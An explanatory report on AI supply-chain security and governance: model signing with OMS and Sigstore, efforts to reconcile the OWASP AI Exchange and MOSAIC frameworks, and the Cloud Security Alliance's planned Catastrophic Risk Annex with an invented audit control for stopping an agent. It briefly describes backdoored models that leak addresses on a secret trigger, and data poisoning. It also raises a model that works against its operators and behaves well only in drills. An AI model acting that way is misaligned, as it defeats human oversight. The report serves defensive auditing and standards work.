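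Jay White of Microsoft led the OpenSSF group with Maruseac and sat on CoSAI's board. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) compares OMS with other formats and recommends OMS. The recommendation is not independent, because Maruseac was one of the paper's five editors and two of the specification's other authors contributed to the paper. Its reasons are technical, such as the claim that some rival tools cannot handle large models, and outsiders can test such claims because the code is public.

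CoSAI's paper, which the board approved on 29 September 2025, adds advice on using signatures. Makers should sign a model as soon as they can after creating it. Users should check the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. Each company should decide which signers it trusts and have its software enforce the decision.

CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. A company at level 1 signs its models. At level 2 it links each signature to those of the models and other components it built on. At level 3 it adds detailed records of how it made each model, in a form that customers' software can check automatically. A bank could then reject any model whose maker lists a dataset the bank doesn't trust. In its 2026 review, CoSAI listed a separate maturity model for AI supply chains as forthcoming.

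### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and describes it as the first major model hub to do so. IBM began signing its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face in October 2025. By 29 April 2026, it was signing its released Granite models for language, vision, speech, search and the detection of harmful content, according to IBM's *Granite*. OpenSSF's AI/ML working group (2026) reported that the AI developer Cohere had also adopted model signing, but did not say for which models.

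OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) names Google's Kaggle as a hub that has integrated the format, but then describes a prototype in which people upload a model as usual and the hub automatically signs it with their identity. Software registries have also moved toward automatic signing. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that the JavaScript registry npm introduced signed build records as an option in 2023. Since July 2025, npm has produced them by default for projects that publish with short-lived credentials. Automatic signing would probably spread faster on model hubs than a tool that each maker has to install.

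There is little data on how common signing is. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face and found signed changes in 132 of them, or 0.21%. These repositories used an older method, in which a person signs individual changes. Outsiders could hardly check the signatures because Hugging Face did not reveal its users' public keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). Nobody appears to have published a count of OMS signatures on a public hub, or of the users who verify them. Verification matters as much as signing, since a signature doesn't protect a developer who never checks it.

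IBM calls model signing experimental, and the tool's October 2025 release was labeled "alpha", meaning an early version. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) found that Sigstore was widely used for ordinary software but that people still had trouble using it.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that somebody who could sign as the named identity signed these files, and that nobody has changed them since. The signer doesn't have to be the organisation that trained the model. For example, NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in the NVIDIA catalog. A customer who verifies that copy learns that NVIDIA published it, but still has to trust that NVIDIA got the right files from Meta.

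The timing of the signature also matters. NVIDIA signs just before publication, and Kaggle's prototype signs during the upload. If an insider altered the model before signing, the altered version would get a valid signature. CoSAI therefore recommends a signed record from the end of training as well as one from publication.

Attackers can also misuse the maker's own systems. In December 2024 they compromised Ultralytics, a project that makes image-recognition software. Nesbitt reports that the first malicious releases came out of the project's normal release process with valid signed records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no signed records. The records did not stop the attack, but they helped investigators tell the two batches apart. Sigstore can also fail. In November 2026 Chainguard reported a serious flaw that could have let attackers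 forge signatures, and the maintainers fixed it the same day.

Even when the accounts and the signing system are secure, a signature is no evidence of how the model behaves. Suppose the maker trained the furniture shop's model to reveal customers' addresses whenever an email contained a secret phrase. Specialists call this a backdoor. The developer's checks would all succeed, because the files are exactly the ones the maker signed. They would also succeed if an outsider had planted the backdoor by corrupting the training data without the maker's knowledge, or if the model had been badly trained without anyone intending harm.

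CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells makers to test their models as well. But it overstates the legal protection when it claims that makers who sign their models are "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature can help a maker show that a harmful copy differs from the one it released, but if the harm came from the original files, the signature would be evidence against the maker.

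### Signed claims about training and testing

CoSAI wants model makers to sign the hashes of a model's files, along with statements about how they produced the model and how it performed in tests. Users have to trust the signer more for the claims that are harder for outsiders to check.

| Signed claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| These files have these hashes | Hash the files again |
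| This compressed copy comes from that model | Repeat the compression and compare the hashes |
| The maker trained the model on these datasets and no others | Usually impractical |
| The model achieved this score in a test | Repeat the test on the same files |

In ordinary software, signed records of each production step can expose tampering. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) gives the example of xz, a compression program. An attacker who had become a maintainer put a backdoor into the published archive but not into the public source code. If the project had required signed records of every step, verification would have failed, because the archive contained files missing from the source.

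Nobody can compare a dataset with a model's weights in this way. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that there is no efficient method for tying signed records of training data to the finished model. A maker can sign a list of datasets, but the user has to trust that the list is complete. Repeating the training to check would usually cost far too much. OpenSSF has set up one group to work on records of a model's whole history and another, with Intel and Purdue University, to work on checking models with graphics processors.

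Compression takes much less computation to repeat. Many people run a compressed copy of a model, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party often makes the copy, so the original maker's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded the environment in which the publisher had built the compression software, partly because the file format has no field for it. The environment matters because processors can round differently when they multiply two numbers and add a third, which can change the compressed weights and therefore the hash, even when everyone is honest.

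Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four of the repositories. They could reproduce one exactly using only the information on the models' pages. When they also supplied the rounding behaviour and the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, they could reproduce seven on a common type of processor. They did the same for a third party's compressed copy of one of IBM's Granite models. Publishers could therefore make many copies checkable by disclosing a little more. Even without a record of the settings, users can sometimes check a copy by guessing them.

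Test results are also fairly easy to check if the model is open-weight. Suppose the maker of a medical model signs a statement that the model got a drug dose wrong in one answer out of 200. A hospital can confirm that it has the same files and run the test again. This is useful for AI safety because evaluators and users can be sure they are discussing the same version of a model. If the hospital trains the model further or compresses it, the hashes change, so it knows that the old result may no longer apply. CoSAI leaves safety outside its scope, but it accepts that signed claims could include information about safety and bias.

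Most of this remains a plan. In April 2025 Google (2025) announced a CoSAI group to work on signing evaluations and model cards, which are short documents about a model's purpose and limits. The October 2025 version of the tool still described signed model cards as a future idea. IBM has published machine-readable disclosures about Granite 4.0. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* presents them as a first step towards a fuller record of how the company builds, trains and tests its models.

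Signing a claim doesn't make it true. A maker could run a test ten times and sign the best result, or use questions that the model had already seen in training. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide whether to trust the signer before they rely on the claim, and trust that signer less if the claim turns out to be false. Lowering trust in this way depends on somebody discovering that the claim is false. A signature does make a dishonest maker easier to hold to account, because the maker cannot quietly change the statement later and would find it hard to deny having made it.

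Other organisations can sign their own claims about the same files. A hospital that doubts the model's maker could ask an independent laboratory to test the model and sign the result, or it could rely on an outside audit. It would then have to trust that the laboratory or auditor is honest and competent.

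## MOSAIC and the OWASP AI Exchange: reconciling competing frameworks

CoSAI is one of many bodies that publish guidance on securing AI. If the developer of the furniture shop's assistant opens ten documents from ten respected bodies, they may find ten definitions of "AI risk". SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) gives this as the reason seven organisations agreed to coordinate their guidance. SANS trains security staff, and its chief of research, Rob T. Lee, said students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from the sources they respect.

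Other specialists have noticed the same problem. In its guide to responding to AI incidents, OWASP (2025) found no widely accepted definition of an AI incident. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that each existing framework covers only "slices" of the subject, and proposes a new one. Each new framework also gives developers another document to read.

The damage is harder to establish. SANS reports that 60% of organisations say their teams lack the skills to defend against current threats, and that 27% have had breaches linked to skills shortages. But a team can lack skills even when all its guidance agrees. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) instead identifies the gap between frameworks and what organisations put into practice as the most pressing problem. If that is right, common definitions will help less than MOSAIC's founders hope.

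### A guide that anyone can edit

MOSAIC grew out of the OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI security and privacy. Rob van der Veer of the Dutch consultancy Software Improvement Group founded the Exchange in October 2022 within OWASP, the software security non-profit. In November 2026 it had 383 pages describing threats to AI systems and the controls, or countermeasures, for each.

The text is in a public GitHub repository, and outsiders can suggest changes through a link on every page. OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* puts the authors' group at more than 170 selected experts. The list of contributors credits 83 people from 25 countries, so many of the authors have presumably written little. Three people lead the project, with van der Veer as lead editor.

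CoSAI lets other bodies adopt its work through licence agreements. The Exchange instead gives up its copyright, so a standards committee can copy its text without asking or giving credit. The UK government lists the Exchange as a reference in its *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which is modest evidence that people outside OWASP find it useful.

The OWASP AI Exchange's leaders describe its ambitions in two ways. The *AI Exchange Charter* states the aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", while the overview claims that the Exchange is already, informally, "the standard in AI security".

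### The European security standard

The Exchange has an official route into formal standards through Van der Veer, who is OWASP's liaison to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national bodies. Member states also elected him co-editor of prEN 18282, a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems.

The draft is meant to help companies meet the security requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. If the European Commission accepts the finished standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, it will be a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following a CoSAI document does not give a company this presumption.

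The Exchange says it contributed 70 pages to the European draft and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. The bibliography of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), begins on page 55, so the committee probably condensed or dropped much of what it received. The number of pages contributed is therefore a poor measure of the volunteers' influence.

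Progress has been slow. In February 2025, van der Veer told OWASP's board in *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025) that the working group had approved the contribution and that the Commission and EU countries were being consulted. According to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft was due to be submitted to a public enquiry in August 2025, but it was submitted in May 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists a comment deadline of 15 July and a starting price of €149.80 for the draft, while the Exchange's own text is free.

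A formal vote comes after the enquiry. In November the text was still a draft, according to the Exchange's home page, so companies cannot yet rely on it to show that they comply with the law. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act covers quality management instead, and the Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026).

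The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the organisations that write these standards more open.

### An afternoon in Arlington

On 21 April 2026 the Exchange and SANS held an invitation-only forum in Arlington, near Washington. Van der Veer led the session. Participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. By the end of the afternoon they had agreed to form MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination.

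MOSAIC's seven founding organisations were OWASP, SANS, NIST, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML). CIS publishes lists of recommended security measures, and BIML studies the security of machine learning. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* counts eight founders because OWASP has two AI projects in the group.

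They agreed to share their plans in a standard form, including each group's scope, roadmap and expected publications. They also agreed to seek common definitions of safety, security and risk. Each organisation would stay independent, and MOSAIC would not write a framework of its own. Van der Veer said MOSAIC's job was to connect the existing ones.

The founders later described the plan slightly differently. SANS promised coordination without more committees. CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) announced working groups that would start immediately, and listed publishing "clear, practical best practices" among MOSAIC's aims. These could easily become one more document for the developer to reconcile with the others.

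The agreement was also less binding than the announcements suggest. Participants had made personal commitments, but MOSAIC's *Roadmap* sets out a plan for their organisations to approve a charter "at an institutional level", so the organisations themselves had not yet committed.

### Following one threat through the map

At the launch, the Exchange presented a map of AI security guidance built on OpenCRE (Open Common Requirement Enumeration), a free platform that van der Veer, Spyros Gasteratos and others had created for software security. Volunteers link each section of a standard to a shared topic, which connects it to every other section linked to that topic.

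Linking each framework once to a set of shared topics takes much less work than comparing frameworks directly. Ten frameworks make 45 pairs to compare, and an eleventh adds ten more. *Improving OpenCRE*, a university thesis by Klein Breteler, criticises an older map of standards for internet-connected devices because people had to update it by hand.

Suppose the furniture shop's developer is worried about poisoned training data and starts with OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats*. It defines data poisoning as an attacker manipulating the data a model learns from to change its behaviour. In one example, an attacker adds pictures of houses, labelled as fighter planes, to the training data for a missile's camera system. Its references link to the OpenCRE topic "Data poisoning of train/finetune/augmentation data", which links to seven entries in other documents. Three of them show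 how widely entries under the same topic can differ.

| Framework | Title of the linked entry | Main difference from the Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Poison Training Data | Covers training data, but not documents the model looks up while answering |
| OWASP's top ten for language models | Data and Model Poisoning | Also covers tampering with the model itself |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Targeted Poisoning | Covers one kind of poisoning and defines it differently |

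The first difference matters if the shop's assistant reads a file of delivery terms before it replies. If a fraudster alters that file, the Exchange counts it as data poisoning, because its definition includes information added to a prompt. MITRE lists poisoning looked-up documents as a separate technique, so a developer who reads only the linked entry could protect the training data and leave the file unprotected.

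The Exchange and NIST also use "targeted poisoning" for different things. The Exchange treats it as another name for a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that makes the assistant reveal addresses. In NIST's terms, a targeted attack makes the model get particular inputs wrong, such as every question about one customer's order, while a backdoor has a trigger that the attacker can add to any message. The shop can look for a targeted attack by testing the orders it considers sensitive, but to find a backdoor it has to search for a phrase it doesn't know. The Exchange's account of backdoors links to NIST's section on targeted poisoning, so a developer who follows the link will read about a different attack.

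The European draft divides the subject differently again, with one clause for data poisoning and another for model poisoning. Each clause has measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. A company that had treated OWASP's combined entry as a single task would need to split its evidence between the two clauses.

OpenCRE still saved the developer hours of searching by hand, finding seven relevant passages in a few minutes. But a link shows only that two passages deal with the same subject. Koen Sandbrink of the Dutch national cyber security centre, quoted by Software Improvement Group, said that organisations that already comply with one standard need not take the same measure twice. Skipping a measure is safe only when someone has checked that the linked sections require the same one.

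The links also need maintenance. Data poisoning was fourth in OWASP's 2025 list for language models and is fifth in the August 2026 edition, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes. The Exchange's references already use the new number.

### What MOSAIC has delivered

Two weeks after the forum, van der Veer (2026) told the OWASP board in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* that MOSAIC would at worst be a map of a few initiatives in a standard format, plus some issues to work on, such as terminology. At best, many organisations would use it to find experts, align their work and speak with "one voice".

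By June it had a website, a roadmap and a public repository, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, which had no releases. Work was in progress on shared definitions and an "initiative card", a standard form for each group to describe its plans. NIST was to lead the first joint topic, how to establish the identity of AI agents.

The founders set 1 August 2026 as the target for a final charter. As of early December, MOSAIC does not appear to have published one, or any agreed definition of safety, security or risk. The founders may have made progress in private, and seven months is a short time for organisations that need their own boards' approval. The most useful result so far is the OpenCRE map, and most of the work behind it came before MOSAIC.

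### Defining safety without safety researchers

None of the founders is an AI safety research group. NIST comes closest, since its AI Risk Management Framework covers both safety and security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Working Group* describes its subject as the "safe, secure, and responsible adoption" of AI, which is much broader than research on how models fail. Academics, journalists, officials and people from the Aspen Institute and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also attended the forum. Some of them may have known the safety literature well, but the founders will write the definitions.

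Attackers can poison training data with false facts, but false facts can also enter by mistake. The Exchange calls the accidental case a real risk but places it outside the scope of security, which is reasonable for a security guide. A hospital, however, faces the same danger from a wrong drug dose whether it came from an attacker or a typing error. If security specialists define safety as whatever their own documents leave out, the hospital will have a name for the accidental error but no advice on preventing it.

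MOSAIC could invite safety researchers, but its membership is open to "any mature initiative working seriously on AI security", and a group that studies misaligned models or biased medical advice may not think this describes it. The founders could solve this with little effort by asking such groups to review the definition of safety before adopting it.

### Why there are so many frameworks

Some of the overlap is useful. MITRE ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, OWASP's top ten is meant to raise awareness quickly, and the European draft sets requirements that a company can be tested against. A single document written for all three purposes would probably serve each of them less well. Organisations will also agree to light coordination. Few would have joined in an afternoon if they had been required to withdraw their own guidance.

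But an organisation also gains from having its own framework. The Exchange offers sponsors visibility and a chance to help develop standards and regulations. Cisco can point customers to a framework with its name on it. When Google donated a map of AI risks to CoSAI in September 2025, CoSAI (2025) promised "a common language", much as MOSAIC did seven months later. Most of the burden of the overlap falls on readers, who have little say in whether a framework continues.

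In his message to the OWASP board, Van der Veer wanted to reduce duplication, but he also asked the board to hurry because he did not want another founder to start a rival repository. He called it "OWASP's window of opportunity". He also wrote, with pride, that coordination of this kind had never happened in cyber security generally. That lack of precedent is also a reason to doubt that goodwill will be enough.

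On 1 September 2026 OWASP's other AI project, the GenAI Security Project, published a second map, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*. It links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and MITRE. Its purpose is somewhat different from the first map's, since it is designed to help companies find gaps in their controls. But two founding members of MOSAIC, both within OWASP, now maintain separate guides to many of the same documents.

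The evidence so far supports the sceptics, although it covers only a few months. If a founder changed its own text to reach agreement, that would be evidence against them. The Exchange and NIST could start by agreeing on one meaning of "targeted poisoning", which would take little work from either.

The law may bring more agreement than MOSAIC does. If prEN 18282 becomes a harmonised standard, companies that sell high-risk AI systems in Europe will have a commercial reason to adopt its terms, and people who maintain other frameworks will have a reason to follow. The Exchange and OpenCRE would probably match it closely. That would be convenient for users, but it would be weak evidence of a wider consensus, because van der Veer founded the Exchange, helped create OpenCRE and co-edits the standard.

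## The Catastrophic Risk Annex: turning AI safety concerns into audit requirements

The Cloud Security Alliance, one of MOSAIC's founders, runs a programme in which companies publish evidence about the security of their AI systems and, at the higher level, have outside auditors check it. In April 2026 the Alliance announced the Catastrophic Risk Annex, a planned addition to the programme that would set requirements for the most serious dangers AI safety researchers study, such as a system that people can no longer control. Unlike CoSAI, which leaves safety outside its scope, the Alliance is trying to write safety questions into a security standard.

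### Controls, questionnaires and a public registry

Tripwire describes the Alliance as a non-profit founded in 2008 to work on cloud security assurance. A hospital that rents computing power usually can't inspect the supplier's data centre, so the Alliance wrote a standard list of requirements and a questionnaire based on it, and opened a public registry where suppliers post their answers. It has since done the same for AI.

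The list for AI is the AI Controls Matrix, first released in July 2025. Each control is a specific requirement that an auditor can check, such as keeping logs. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 controls in 18 subject areas. The matrix extends the Alliance's older one for cloud services, so much of it is ordinary security, including background checks for new staff, the return of equipment when people leave, and a ban on leaving confidential data visible on an unattended desk. Thirteen controls deal with protecting models. A few go well beyond security and require a company to assess its systems for bias or set up an ethics committee.

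Bregkou also compares the matrix with other frameworks. Of the 247 controls, 50 have a full counterpart in the EU's AI Act, 112 a partial one and 85 none. These figures don't measure how much of the Act the matrix covers, so a company cannot use them to judge how close it is to complying with the law.

The assurance programme is called STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk). The table shows the types of STAR listing for AI services, based on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* and its overview, *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*.

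| Listing | What the company submits | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Answers to a questionnaire, now 320 questions long | Nobody outside the company |
| Level 1 with a "Valid-AI-ted" badge | The same answers | Software that grades them automatically |
| Level 2 | Answers that have been through the grading software, plus an outside certificate or report | An independent auditor |

Level 2 opened on 20 November 2025, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first companies to reach it. According to the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a company at the time needed a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. It can now instead use a certificate for general information security or a type of auditor's report that American customers often request.

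A customer has to read a registry listing closely to know what it means. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that Anthropic had already posted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the registry when the programme began in October 2025. That certificate shows a company has a system for managing AI, not that any particular model is safe.

The automatic grading needs similar care. When the Cloud Security Alliance introduced it for cloud suppliers, members could submit their answers as often as they liked and non-members could resubmit up to ten times. After each attempt, the company privately received a score for every question. A company can use those scores to improve its security, but it can also use them to improve its answers without changing its security.

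### How an auditor reaches a finding

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, which instructs auditors who examine companies that make models. Its instructions on sandboxing are among the most detailed. The sandboxing control requires a company to run AI tools and plugins in isolated environments, so that they cannot accidentally affect critical systems or help an intruder move from one system to another.

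An auditor begins by interviewing the engineers and reading the company's rules on isolation. The auditor then obtains a list of every model, tool and plugin and compares it with other records. If the company lists nine plugins but its public documentation describes ten, the tenth may not have been isolated. Next, the auditor picks a sample of these components, giving more attention to the riskier ones, and examines their settings, security tests and monitoring. Finally, the auditor judges how well the isolation works.

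If the evidence falls short, the auditor records a finding. The company then has to write a repair plan that puts the most serious problems first, and name the people responsible for the repairs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends testing each repair to confirm that it worked, and keeping a record that links it to the finding.

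This procedure works well for plugins because the auditor can count them and inspect their settings. Under the same instructions, the auditor is also supposed to verify that the company's "alignment techniques" are adequate. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, and researchers have no agreed test for it. The Alliance sets no threshold either, so a security auditor has to rely on professional judgement.

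The existing control on human supervision is weak in a different way, because none of its six audit steps requires the auditor to watch somebody stop the system. The control requires measures to "ensure human oversight and control of the AI system". The auditor checks that the model's maker has documented such measures, that they comply with regulations and reflect the level of risk, and that staff carry them out, measure their performance and review them.

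Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that people often confuse oversight with control, which they define as operational and happening beforehand or in real time. A committee that reads a monthly report on an AI system oversees it, but cannot control what the system does on a given day. The Alliance's requirement mentions both, and an auditor could find plenty of evidence for one while learning little about the other.

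### What the annex is meant to add

In *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance accepts that existing controls are not good enough for extreme risks, calling many of them too abstract to validate, too static to capture what a system does while running, and too narrow to deal with failures of whole systems. The annex will cover events with "large-scale, irreversible, and society-wide consequences", including the loss of human oversight. The Alliance intends to identify the existing controls that matter most for such events, write new ones where it finds gaps, and define the evidence an independent assessor should ask for.

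The April announcement set out four phases:

| Dates | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | Write controls on subjects such as limits on autonomy, the use of tools and containment; list high-risk scenarios; decide what evidence to require |
| October to December 2026 | Develop tests of resistance to jailbreaks, restrictions on tools, and the ability to contain a system or undo its actions |
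| January to June 2027 | Try the controls on AI developers, other businesses and cloud companies; train assessors |
| July to December 2027 | Publish results in the STAR registry and a report on the state of such controls |

The planned evidence includes logs from running systems, the results of red teaming, and drills in which staff practise responding to an incident. Logs and drills would be a real change from the six steps on human supervision, because they record what happened when somebody tried to use a control. In *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance also promises a focus on what people can test in systems already in use.

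The CSAI Foundation, a charity that the Cloud Security Alliance set up for AI security and safety, is running the project. It has brought together experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security to write the controls and look for weaknesses in them. Qualified experts and members of the foundation's executive advisory committee can join. The Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* page names the two leaders, Daniele Catteddu and John Yeoh, both senior Alliance staff, but none of the experts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many safety researchers are taking part or how much influence they have.

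Another participant is the AI Resilience Center of Excellence, which the foundation launched in August with Rubrik as lead founding partner, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Resilience Center Of Excellence* (2026). Rubrik sells data recovery software, and the annex is due to include tests of whether a company can undo an AI system's actions, so that requirement deserves as much scrutiny as CoSAI's advice to buy special hardware.

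The Alliance does not appear to have published a draft of the controls as of early December 2026. In its August announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) still described their development as future work and reduced the four phases to three: writing the controls, having the expert group test them, and trying them in pilot audits. Under the April timetable, the first phase should have ended in September, but the project page gives a looser schedule, with writing continuing into 2027, so the missing draft may not mean the project is late. For now, nobody outside the project can judge whether the new controls are more precise than the old ones.

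### Safety money for a security standard

The project's "founding benefactor" is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Alliance says the grant pays for independent, non-commercial research, but the amount does not appear to be public.

This funder has supported work on standards before. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists a $713,000 grant from February 2024 for developing risk management frameworks and analysing AI standards. Under its old name, the funder was also a partner in the 2023 NSF programme that excluded research on attackers. Its support for the annex gives AI safety philanthropic money to an organisation whose members and methods come from computer security.

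There is a good case for funding such work with a grant. Customers ask suppliers about data leaks because they have suffered from them, but few ask about the loss of human control over AI. Companies that have to pass an audit also have little reason to pay for a harder one. CoSAI's sponsors fund what they can agree on, while a philanthropist can fund a subject that no vendor has asked for.

Grant funding also makes the project dependent on its funder, and the project may struggle after December 2027 if the funder loses interest. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of grants depends on two stock market listings. A funder whose future budget grows with the value of AI companies is not wholly independent of them, although it has no obvious reason to want weak controls.

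### An audit control for "humans can stop the system"

The annex has no published text, so this section uses an invented control to show what its writers have to do. In this example, a cloud company has an AI agent that moves customers' files between servers to save electricity. The safety aim is that humans can stop the agent.

Existing rules are a useful start. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The safe state matters because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database might leave a hospital without its records. HITRUST, another organisation that certifies security, requires a design that lets operators intervene in actions such as sending emails or changing records. Neither text specifies how quickly the intervention has to work.

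An auditor needs something more exact, for example:

*At any hour, a trained member of staff can halt the agent within 60 seconds. The agent then starts no new moves, and separate software completes or reverses any move in progress. The company tests this every month on the live service, and again whenever it changes the model.*

| Evidence | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|
| List of every running copy of the agent | Compares it with the company's server records |
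| Staff rota and access permissions | Checks that someone on every shift can use the control |
| Logs of past drills, kept outside the agent's reach | Measures the time from the order to the agent's last action |
| A new drill | Chooses the time without warning and watches |
| Records of failed drills | Checks that a later drill confirmed the repair |

Imagine that the company has run 12 monthly drills and the agent stopped within 20 seconds every time. The auditor notices that all 12 were on weekday mornings and asks for one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The technician on duty lacks permission to use the control and has to wake a manager, so the agent runs for another 11 minutes. The auditor records a finding, the company gives the night staff access, and a second night-time drill succeeds.

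Audits are most useful in cases like this. The company sincerely believed that humans could stop its agent, but for most of the week they could not. The auditor found the problem without any theory of how AI systems fail.

A pass would then establish that staff had stopped this version of the agent, in these conditions, on these dates. It would be much weaker evidence of how often the control fails. A control that fails one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of passing 12 drills in a row (0.8^12). To be 95% confident that the control fails less than once in a thousand attempts, the company would need about 3,000 drills without a failure, which would take 250 years at one a month. Software could run that many in a week, but the calculation assumes that the drills resemble a real emergency, and nobody knows in advance what the emergency will look like.

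The drill begins with an order to stop, but in a real incident staff must first notice that the agent is doing harm and then be willing to interrupt a profitable service. Article 14 warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand* describes supervisors who lack the time, information or authority to intervene, and warns of controls that "look reassuring on paper but fail in operation". An auditor could test whether staff would intervene by staging a fault without telling them, just as a bank's red team keeps its exercise secret from the defenders.

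Setting the time limit is also a safety decision. An agent that takes 20 actions a second can take 1,200 in the minute the control allows. That may be tolerable if the agent is handling holiday photographs, but not if it is handling hospital records. The auditor can check that the control works within a minute, but someone who understands the possible harm has to decide whether a minute is short enough.

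### Known faults and unknown ones

Supporters of auditing can point to what the company had to settle before the auditor arrived. Anybody could agree with the sentence "Humans can stop the system." The control replaced it with a time limit, a person on each shift and a log, so people who disagree about the company's safety can at least look at the same evidence. Customers can compare suppliers, and a supplier that fails knows what to repair. Many catastrophic scenarios probably include an ordinary lapse of this sort, such as a missing permission or an unlisted copy of a system.

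Critics can reply that the method comes from a field in which requirements change slowly. A rule about unattended desks stays sensible from year to year, and a yearly check will tell an auditor most of what matters. But an AI developer may replace its model several times between annual audits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Valid-AI-ted* describes an ambition to update the evidence continuously, so that customers could see a supplier's status day by day. That would help with outdated evidence, but not with failures that nobody has thought to look for.

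The Alliance's own examples show how hard this is. It wants assessors to verify that controls requiring human approval "cannot be bypassed", which no sample of tests can prove. It would be more honest to require the company to report who tested the control, how much time and access they had, and what they found. The Alliance also wants to validate the detection of "emergent behavior", which generally means behaviour that a system's developers did not expect. An assessor can stage strange behaviour and see whether it triggers an alert, but can only stage behaviour that somebody has already imagined.

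The objection is strongest for a model that works against its operators. If the model can tell drills from real use, its good behaviour in drills is poor evidence of how it will behave in real use, and more drills of the same kind would not help much.

But some controls work regardless of why a model misbehaves, and an auditor can check them directly. One example is the code that limits which orders the furniture shop's assistant can open. Limits on autonomy, restrictions on tools and containment, which the Alliance put first, are mostly of this type and are the part of the annex most likely to succeed. Controls that rely on predicting or detecting a model's intentions will be much harder to audit, and the writers should label them as experimental.

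A failed audit is also more informative than a successful one. The three o'clock drill proved that the control did not work at night, while the 12 successes proved little. A registry of badges obscures this, because customers mostly see who has passed. Heidy Khlaaf's warning about false reassurance from security scores applies even more strongly here, since a company might use a badge for catastrophic risk to justify giving its system more freedom. A listing could reduce that danger by stating the exact version tested, the date, the conditions and the scenarios the auditor left out.

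The pilot audits planned for 2027 should provide the first real evidence about the controls. They can show whether two auditors who examine the same system reach the same findings, and whether auditors notice faults that the company has planted for them to find. The Alliance says the pilots will prove that the controls work, but a pilot in which no catastrophe occurs cannot show that the controls prevented one. If the Alliance publishes the pilot results, along with any controls it dropped because nobody could test them, safety researchers will be able to see which of their concerns an auditor can check and which still need research.

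## Akrites: AI companies and open-source maintainers repairing software together

The annex's auditors will have to search for faults in AI systems, but in open-source software, AI models now find flaws faster than people can repair them. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check each report before they change any code. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, in which AI developers and other large companies help maintainers with this work.

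### Ten reports a day

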